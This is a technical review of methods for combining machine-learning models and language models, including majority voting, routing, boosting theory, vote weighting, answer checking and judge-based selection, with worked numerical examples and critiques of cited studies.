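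Another test in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* shows that adding a second model can lower accuracy even when that model is only a little weaker. The aggregator first merged 30 answers from Qwen2-7B over several rounds, then received answers from a second model. Adding Llama, which is as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding DeepSeek-Coder, which is about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

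Tieman and Markou compared diverse groups of models with other groups of equal average accuracy, but not with the best member. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more right answers on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because a majority of the five models agreed less often.

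### Sending each question to one model

A router reads a question and sends it to the model most likely to answer it correctly. It avoids the problem of outvoting, and a perfect router would reach the oracle's accuracy. On Chen's easier mix of tests, the best of the 15 models scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, so perfect routing would have added 4.4 points. Chen tried four routers and measured how much of the available gain each one recovered:

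| Router | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Separate prediction of whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Direct prediction of the best model for the question | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, with a description of each model's strengths | 0% |

Even the 9% could easily be zero, since its confidence interval runs from −67% to 50%. The third router lost more accuracy than perfect routing would have gained. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the model that was best overall, so its routing gained nothing over using that model alone.

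Chen concludes that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when the strong ones disagree. The comparison of all four routers covers only the easier tests, where routing could gain little. On MMLU-Pro, the oracle scored 12 points above the best model, but Chen reports that routing did worse than always using the best model there too.

### Varying the question instead of the model

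One model can also give different answers to different forms of the same question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had a model write three interpretations of each yes/no question. They compared a vote among one model's answers to the three versions with a vote among three models answering the same version. They used three older GPT models from OpenAI and three older Llama models from Meta, and compared each vote with its best member.

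| Average difference from the best member, in points | GPT models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among three models | −3.7 | −10.5 |
| Vote among three interpretations | −1.4 | +11.1 |

Rosales and Miret conclude that varying the interpretation is better. The comparison among GPT models supports this, though neither vote beat its best member on average.

The large gain for Llama models is doubtful. On the StrategyQA data set, Llama 2 answered 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly under the three interpretations, far below chance, but the vote among those three answers scored 53.8%. A vote can be right only if at least one of the answers is right, so its accuracy could be at most 23.8%, the sum of the three scores. The votes and the individual answers must have been scored differently.

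Asking the original question once is also a more useful baseline for a user, and voting gave the best model in the study no gain over it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, GPT-4 scored 80.4% on the original questions. Voting among its three interpretations scored 77.9%, and voting among the three GPT models scored 77.3%. Across all six models and three data sets, voting over interpretations beat asking the original question in 9 of 18 cases.

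### Choosing members by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently and their outputs are combined optimally, the best group of a given size always consists of the most accurate models. Choosing a less accurate model over a more accurate one can therefore help only because of how its errors relate to those of the others.

Groups of models chosen by their information-based selection rule made fewer errors than equally large groups of the most accurate models. On the medical questions, the rule's error was 16.3%, which was 0.7 points lower. On 10,000 yes/no questions made from MMLU, a group of six chosen by the rule had an error of 14.1%, which was 0.8 points lower.

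The ensembles' lead over the best single model is about as small. The best single models were GPT-5-chat, with an error of 16.9% on the medical questions, and GPT-4.1, with 15.0% on MMLU. The comparison is approximate because these figures come from a single run, while the ensemble results are averages over several. Still, it suggests that combining the most accurate models reduced error by less than one percentage point while using five or six times as many model calls.

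As more models were added, the error on MMLU eventually rose, reaching about 17.1% with all 13, which is worse than GPT-4.1 alone. The combining rule needs past examples of every pattern of votes, and 13 yes/no votes can form 8,192 patterns. Only 8,000 questions were available, so many patterns were rare or missing.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, and many methods combine models by averaging these probabilities before choosing an answer. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that an answer drawn at random from the average is no more likely to be right than one drawn from the best model. The drawn answer's chance of being right is the average of the models' own chances, which can't exceed the highest of them. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling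 from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) makes the related point that sampling from the average is equivalent to picking one model at random and using its answer.

The proof doesn't cover taking the most probable answer from the average, which works more like a vote. It also doesn't cover other ways of combining probabilities. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.4 but favour different wrong ones:

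| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Smaller of the two, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last two rules favour answers that both models give a reasonable probability. They help here because the models' errors differ. If both models gave wrong answer A a probability of 0.5 and wrong answer B 0.1, the right answer would stay at 0.40 under every rule. A weak model can also make these two rules less accurate, because the right answer loses most of its probability if one model rates it very unlikely.

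Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts requires summing over infinitely many possible texts. Multiplying probabilities one word at a time avoids this sum but distorts the result. Chan and colleagues showed this by combining two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", for GPT-2, an early language model. The word-by-word method gave too much weight to generic endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", which as a whole fits both prompts.

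The proposed solution, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several drafts in parallel. At each step it weights each draft by how well the draft fits the combined probabilities, and it regularly replaces unpromising drafts with copies of promising ones. More drafts bring the result closer to the exact combination.

Chan and colleagues combined either two prompts for one model or two different models, using ten drafts and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each combination with the better of its two members, measured by the chance that one randomly drawn answer is right. The combinations generally beat the better member on database queries, school mathematics, word sorting and structured documents, but not on MMLU. Taking the smaller of the two members' probabilities worked best overall, while the common averaging methods scored below the members' average accuracy.

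This is evidence that two models together can do better than the better one alone. But the comparison is with a single answer, and ten drafts scored under two models or prompts take far more compute. Comparing against a vote among many answers from the better model would be a harder test.

### Where weaker models did win

Repeated sampling also works for small models and is hard to beat with more elaborate methods. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested it on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work never beat a vote among repeated answers when both generated the same amount of text, and they were significantly worse in six comparisons. Each comparison used the same small model for both methods, so the result doesn't show that repeated sampling lets a small model catch up with a large one.

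Several weaker models can beat the best one in tasks where their outputs are scores that can be averaged. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) used language models to predict which parts of a text attract readers' attention. An average of four models, excluding the best one, beat the best model when both were combined with the same simple rule based on position in the text. The lead was 0.021 on the paper's scale, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.035. With no Gemini model in the average, the lead shrank to 0.013 and disappeared in one variant of the test.

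In *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026), an equal-weight combination of several model configurations beat the best single configuration on all four quality measures. This result held in every repetition on resampled data. The combined models were no longer among the strongest in 2026.

*Diversity over Scale* (2026) used a test that allows all the comparisons at once. Five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters worked together on 21 machine-learning competitions, repeatedly improving a program with measurable performance.

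| Compared with | Result of the five small models together |
|---|---|
| Average small model | 25.4% better |
| Best small model overall | 5.8% better, not statistically significant |
| Best small model for each competition, known only afterwards | 6.1% better, not statistically significant |
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 16.7% better |
| A model with 122 billion parameters | 7.1% worse |

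The group beat a much larger model, but its clearest advantage over its members was that nobody had to know in advance which one was best. Its task also resembles Hong and Page's search more than a vote. A new program replaces the old one if it scores higher, so a useful idea from one member can be kept without the others' support.

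## Can boosting, weighting or checking answers rescue weak members?

A plain vote, unlike the competitions in *Diversity over Scale*, has no score that shows which answer is better. It also counts every member equally and does nothing to make their errors fall on different cases. Boosting spreads the errors out by training each member on the mistakes of earlier ones, but it needs a learner that can be retrained. Weighting counts the votes of reliable members more heavily, which requires knowing how accurate and how independent the members are. Checking replaces the vote with a search for one answer that passes a test, so it needs a way to recognise a right answer.

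### Three members that cover for one another

Kearns argued in 1988 that running a weak learner many times and taking a majority vote was not the way to get an accurate model. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that a different procedure can turn a learner that is right on 51% of cases, under every distribution of the cases, into a model as accurate as one likes. It follows that if no efficient method can learn a class of yes/no problems to 99.9% accuracy, none can reliably beat guessing on every distribution.

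His construction trains three members, here called F, G and H:

1. F trains on the original cases.
2. G trains on a mix in which F is right on exactly half of the cases and wrong on the other half. F is no better than a coin toss on this mix, so G can beat chance only by learning something that F missed.
3. H trains only on cases where F and G disagree.

The three then vote. Suppose each has an error rate of a on its own training mix. Let u be the share of original cases on which F and G are both wrong, and v the share on which only G is wrong. F's mistakes make up a share a of the original cases but half of G's mix, so each counts 1/(2a) times as much there, and F's successes count 1/(2(1 − a)) times as much. G's error on its mix is therefore

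u/(2a) + v/(2(1 − a)) = a, which gives (1 − a)u + av = 2a²(1 − a).

The vote is wrong when F and G are both wrong, or when they disagree and H is wrong. They disagree on a share v + (a − u) of the cases, so the vote's error is

u + a(v + a − u) = (1 − a)u + av + a² = 3a² − 2a³.

The overlap u has dropped out. With a = 0.4 the result is 0.352, exactly the error of three independent voters at 0.6, although nobody assumed that F, G and H err independently. Treating the trio as one member and repeating the construction lowers the error further:

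| Members | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

The condition "under every distribution" is essential. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of problems on which a learner can beat chance when all cases are equally likely but can't become accurate.

### AdaBoost step by step

Schapire's construction was hard to use in practice. Freund and Schapire introduced a simpler method, AdaBoost, in 1995. For yes/no problems it works like this:

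1. Give every training case the same weight, with all weights adding up to 1.
2. Train a member on the weighted cases. Its error e is the total weight of the cases it gets wrong.
3. Give the member a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − e)/e).
4. Multiply the weight of each case it got wrong by √((1 − e)/e), divide the weight of each case it got right by the same number, and rescale so that the weights add up to 1 again.
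5. Go back to step 2, and after T rounds take a weighted vote of all members.

If ten cases each have a weight of 0.1 and a member gets cases 1 to 3 wrong, its error is 0.3 and its voting weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.42. The factor in step 4 is 1.53, which raises the three missed cases to 0.153 each and lowers the other seven to 0.065. These weights add up to 0.917, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.167 and 0.071. The three missed cases now carry half the total weight, so a copy of the same member would have an error of exactly 0.5 in the next round and get a voting weight of zero.

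If the next two members each miss three other cases, the rounds go as follows:

| Member | Wrong on cases | Weighted error | Voting weight | New weight of cases 1–3 | Cases 4–6 | Cases 7–9 | Case 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 0.300 | 0.42 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 4–6 | 0.214 | 0.65 | 0.106 | 0.167 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 7–9 | 0.136 | 0.92 | 0.061 | 0.096 | 0.167 | 0.026 |

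Each member gets seven of the ten cases right, and the weighted vote gets all ten right. The vote is closest on cases 7 to 9, where members 1 and 2 outvote member 3 by 1.07 to 0.92.

The sums before rescaling, such as 0.917, give a limit on the training error. A case that the final vote gets wrong has been multiplied up at least as much as divided down, so without rescaling its weight would be no lower than at the start. The share of such cases can't exceed the total of the unrescaled weights, which is the product of the sums from all rounds. Each sum equals 2√(e(1 − e)). If every member beats chance by at least g, so that e is at most ½ − g, then

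share of training cases the vote gets wrong ≤ (1 − 4g²)^(T/2) ≤ exp(−2g²T).

This is the same expression as Hoeffding's bound for independent voters, but AdaBoost's bound does not need independence. However, AdaBoost's bound covers only the training cases, and g is the advantage measured after giving more weight to the cases that earlier members misclassified.

### What beating chance on every reweighting demands

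Requiring a small advantage over chance on every reweighting of the training cases is a strong assumption. Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, uses a theorem from game theory to show that if for every weighting some available member has an error of at most ½ − g, then some weighted vote of those members gets every training case right. On each case, the weight behind the right answer exceeds the weight behind the wrong one by at least 2g of the total. AdaBoost is a way of finding such a vote.

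A fixed pool of trained models, such as language models from different developers, fails the requirement if every model gets the same question wrong, so boosting needs a learner that can train new members.

Very shallow trees made poor forests because they all shared the same bias, but they suit boosting much better because each new tree gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, compared methods on 27 benchmark problems. Boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, usually did about as well as full trees grown by C4.5, a standard program. Boosted C4.5 trees generally beat single C4.5 trees by a significant margin.

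The simplest multiclass version of AdaBoost needs members with at least 50% accuracy on the reweighted cases, however many classes there are. A member that is right 35% of the time on a ten-class problem is too weak, even though it does far better than guessing. Other versions split the problem into yes/no questions, such as "is the label 7?", so members only need to beat a coin toss on those questions.

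Low training error does not guarantee accuracy on new cases. Early theory predicted that too many rounds would make a boosted vote fit its training data too closely, and this does happen. In many experiments, however, the error on new cases kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. One explanation is that further rounds widen the margins, the right answer's lead in the weighted vote. Schapire considers this explanation good in outline but the bounds derived from it weak, and Breiman found a vote that had better margins throughout but was less accurate on new cases. Freund and Schapire also warn that boosting can do badly with too little data, overly complex members, or members that are too weak.

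### Why nobody can speed boosting up by adding machines

The members of a random forest can all train at the same time, but boosted members must train in sequence because each one needs weights based on its predecessors' mistakes. For m training cases, AdaBoost needs a number of rounds proportional to ln(m)/g², where g is the members' advantage over random guessing. If that advantage is ten times smaller, AdaBoost needs a hundred times as many rounds, which is tolerable for stumps but not for large neural networks that take days to train.

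A booster could try to save rounds by training many members at once in each round. Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that a method with far fewer than ln(m)/g rounds needs exponentially many calls to the weak learner to match AdaBoost's accuracy. They also found a method that needs only one round but exponentially many calls. Their result did not rule out smaller savings, between ln(m)/g and ln(m)/g² rounds. Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024), in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting*, closed most of that gap. They proved that to reach 99% accuracy with every weak learner, a method needs on the order of 1/g² rounds or a number of calls exponential in d, the largest number of cases that the members can label in every possible way.

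The proof uses a hypothetical weak learner that has a coin for each case, which lands on the right label with probability ½ + g. In each round, the learner tosses every coin once and answers nearly all calls from those tosses, so extra calls within a round give the booster almost no new information. Telling such a coin from a fair one takes about 1/g² tosses, so the booster needs about 1/g² rounds.

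da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024), in *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, then settled the exchange rate up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the number of rounds by a factor of R takes about exp(c × d × R) calls per round, where c is a constant, and no method can do much better. With c = 1 and d = 10, halving the number of rounds would take almost half a billion calls in each one. Their method trains many members on random samples of the weighted cases, as in bagging, and then runs several AdaBoost steps by picking from the finished members.

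These theorems concern the worst case, showing that every fast booster fails with some weak learner. But Lyu and colleagues point to experiments in which similar mixtures of bagging and boosting worked well.

### Wrong labels attract the most weight

Suppose one of 1,000 training cases is mislabelled and every member predicts its true label. AdaBoost counts each of these predictions as a mistake. If each member's weighted error is 0.4, the case's weight grows by a factor of 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25 per round, and after 20 rounds it carries nearly 9% of the total weight. Freund and Schapire note the useful side effect that the cases with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. When there are many such cases, the emphasis on hard cases damages the vote.

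Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that randomly flipped labels can make boosting no more accurate than guessing. Their theorem covers AdaBoost and a broad family of related methods that minimise a penalty which keeps growing as a mistake becomes more confident. For any such method and any nonzero rate of flipped labels, they construct a data set that the method learns easily without the flips but gets only 50% right with them.

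The data set has four cases, all with the true label "yes", and two members that give graded votes. Member 1 votes yes on all four, strongly on one and faintly on the others, so it would be perfect alone. Member 2 is neutral on the case where member 1 is confident, votes yes more firmly on another, and votes faintly no on the remaining two. When copies of the confident case with flipped labels are added, giving member 1 a heavy weight incurs a large penalty. The booster shifts weight to member 2, whose firm yes lowers the penalty more than its two faint mistakes raise it, and so gets both of the cases member 2 misjudges wrong. Stopping early or capping the voting weights does not prevent this.

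Boosters that arrange their members in a flowchart-like structure instead of a weighted vote can tolerate randomly flipped labels. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, therefore attribute boosting's failures on such labels to the restriction to weighted votes, not to the penalty or the algorithm. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, keep the weighted vote but cap how far it can lean either way on any case, so no single wrong label can dominate the training. They prove that the extra error stays within a limit that grows with the share of wrong labels, and they report strong accuracy both with and without such labels.

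### How much should each vote count?

AdaBoost sets its voting weights during training. For members that are already trained, probability theory gives the best weights if the members make errors independently and their accuracies are known.

Take a yes/no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the right answer is yes, a voter with accuracy p says yes with probability p and no with probability 1 − p. If it is no, the two probabilities swap. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and each no vote divides them by the same number for that voter. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the more probable answer is the one with the larger total of

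weight = ln(p/(1 − p)).

These are the log-odds weights. No other rule can do better under these assumptions, because this one picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. AdaBoost uses half this expression, with the weighted error in place of 1 − p. A voter with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one with accuracy 0.4 gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as a no.

Now let one voter at 0.9 join four voters at 0.6. The strong voter's weight is ln 9 = 2.20, and each weak one's is ln 1.5 = 0.41. All four together reach only 1.62, so the optimal rule ignores them and is right 90% of the time. A plain majority of the five is right if the strong voter and at least two weak ones are right, or if the strong voter is wrong and at least three weak ones are right:

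0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 0.786.

Six weak voters, with a combined weight of 2.43, must agree to outweigh the strong one. Accuracy rises only from 0.900 to 0.901, because six weak voters rarely all agree on a right answer that the strong voter misses. With 40 independent weak voters, accuracy would be about 0.95.

With k possible answers and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln(p(k − 1)/(1 − p)). Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers, because voters are less likely to make the same mistake. On four-option questions, the strong voter's weight is 3.30 and a weak voter's is 1.50, so three weak voters who agree can outvote the strong one.

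### Estimated accuracies and shared errors

In practice, the accuracies have to be estimated from graded questions. With 20 questions, the estimate for a voter whose true accuracy is 0.6 typically lies between 0.49 and 0.71, which puts its weight between slightly below zero and 0.90. A voter that gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every voter's count avoids this.

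Mistakes in the estimates need not cost much. Shared errors can, because the rule treats agreement among copies as if it were independent evidence. The next table shows both effects for a strong voter at 0.9 combined with weak voters at 0.6:

| Rule and voters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain majority, four independent weak voters | 0.786 |
| Log-odds weights, same voters | 0.900 |
| Log-odds weights, same voters, weak ones wrongly rated at 0.65 | 0.890 |
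| Log-odds weights, six independent weak voters | 0.901 |
| Log-odds weights, six weak voters that always give the same answer | 0.600 |

In the last row, the six copies together always outweigh the strong voter, so the ensemble is only as good as one weak voter. Accuracy alone can't reveal this, because the copies and the independent voters are equally accurate. Correcting for shared errors requires graded examples of every pattern of votes, and Turkmen and colleagues had too few for their 13 models. Weighting by accuracy alone barely helped Kohli's panel of language models.

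### When one right answer is enough

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Running a program on test inputs shows whether it produces the expected outputs, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a check reliably recognises a right answer, the ensemble no longer needs a majority. With n independent tries that are each right with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

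1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a member answers correctly with probability q = 0.1, the chance that at least one of 30 independent tries is right is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 0.96. A strict majority of the same 30 answers would almost never be right. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/q tries, so a member with q = 0.01 needs about 300. Seven tries at 0.1 succeed slightly more often than one try at 0.5, so the weaker member is more efficient if each try uses less than a seventh as much compute and checking the answers adds little.

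The tries must be independent on each problem, and an average success rate of 0.1 may conceal large differences between problems. If a member succeeds on 20% of its attempts on half of the problems and never on the other half, 30 tries solve practically all of the first half, but further tries can't raise overall success above 50%. A different member might solve some of the remaining problems. Diversity helps more here than in a vote, because perfect checking finds a correct answer whenever any member produces one.

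Real checks can also accept wrong answers. A program may pass its tests and fail on other inputs. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the ensemble outputs the first answer that passes. That answer is right with probability q/(q + (1 − q)f):

| Chance that a try is right | Checker accepts 20% of wrong answers | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
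| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

More tries do not improve these figures, because they also give the checker more wrong answers. A check that accepts almost only right answers from a good member can accept as many wrong answers as right ones from a member that is right once in a hundred tries. Weak members therefore need a stricter checker than strong ones.

### How good must a selector be?

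For an essay or a policy question, no test can certify the right answer, but a judge can still try to pick the best of several. *When Agents Disagree* models how good that judge must be. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, O the quality of the best answer to each question, and s the selector's quality, which is 0 for a random pick and 1 for a perfect one. The expected result is M + s(O − M). It beats the best single member, with quality B, when

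s > (B − M)/(O − M).

In the ten-question example, members A, B and C average 0.7, the best member scores 0.9 and the oracle scores 1, so the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Their majority vote scored 0.8, so s = 0.33. For the 15 language models that answered questions on Colombian law, the threshold is also about 0.67, and the vote's s was about 0.41. Adding a weak member that solves nothing new raises the threshold, because it lowers the average M and leaves the oracle O unchanged.

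The paper tested the idea on 42 tasks, six in each of seven categories that ranged from coding and mathematics to ethics and fiction. Each of five set-ups handled all the tasks, for 210 runs. Judges compared every result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. Three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) made up the panel that selected answers. Because the same panel also scored the results, the paper repeated the scoring with two independent judges:

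| Members | How the final answer came about | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel picks one | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel picks one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
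| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet merges all answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Using different models helped only when the panel made the selection. With different judges, the set-ups ranked in largely the same order, but the differences in the three planned comparisons shrank by 53% to 67%, so the original panel seems to have favoured its own choices. An earlier pilot with eight tasks estimated the threshold at about s = 0.57 (interval 0.48 to 0.65). That estimate is specific to the pilot's models and tasks, since the formula gives a different threshold for every team.

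The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. A panel that simply preferred GPT-5.4 or Gemini to Opus could win without any benefit from combining their answers, and the paper did not compare its teams with the best of the three. The model also assumes that choosing among copies of one member gains nothing. That fits these tasks, on which independent judges called every comparison of the Opus copies with the single Opus answer a tie. The assumption fails where answers are right or wrong and can be checked, as with the member whose chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.96 over thirty tries.

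The best set-up included Claude Haiku, a much weaker model, and cost 2.5 times less than the team with GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that a poor answer makes the best one easier to spot. But this comparison was not planned before the experiment, and the swap changed two things at once by removing GPT-5.4 and adding a second Anthropic model. Under the paper's formula, a weaker member helps only if it raises either the oracle or the selector's ability to choose by enough to offset the lower average.
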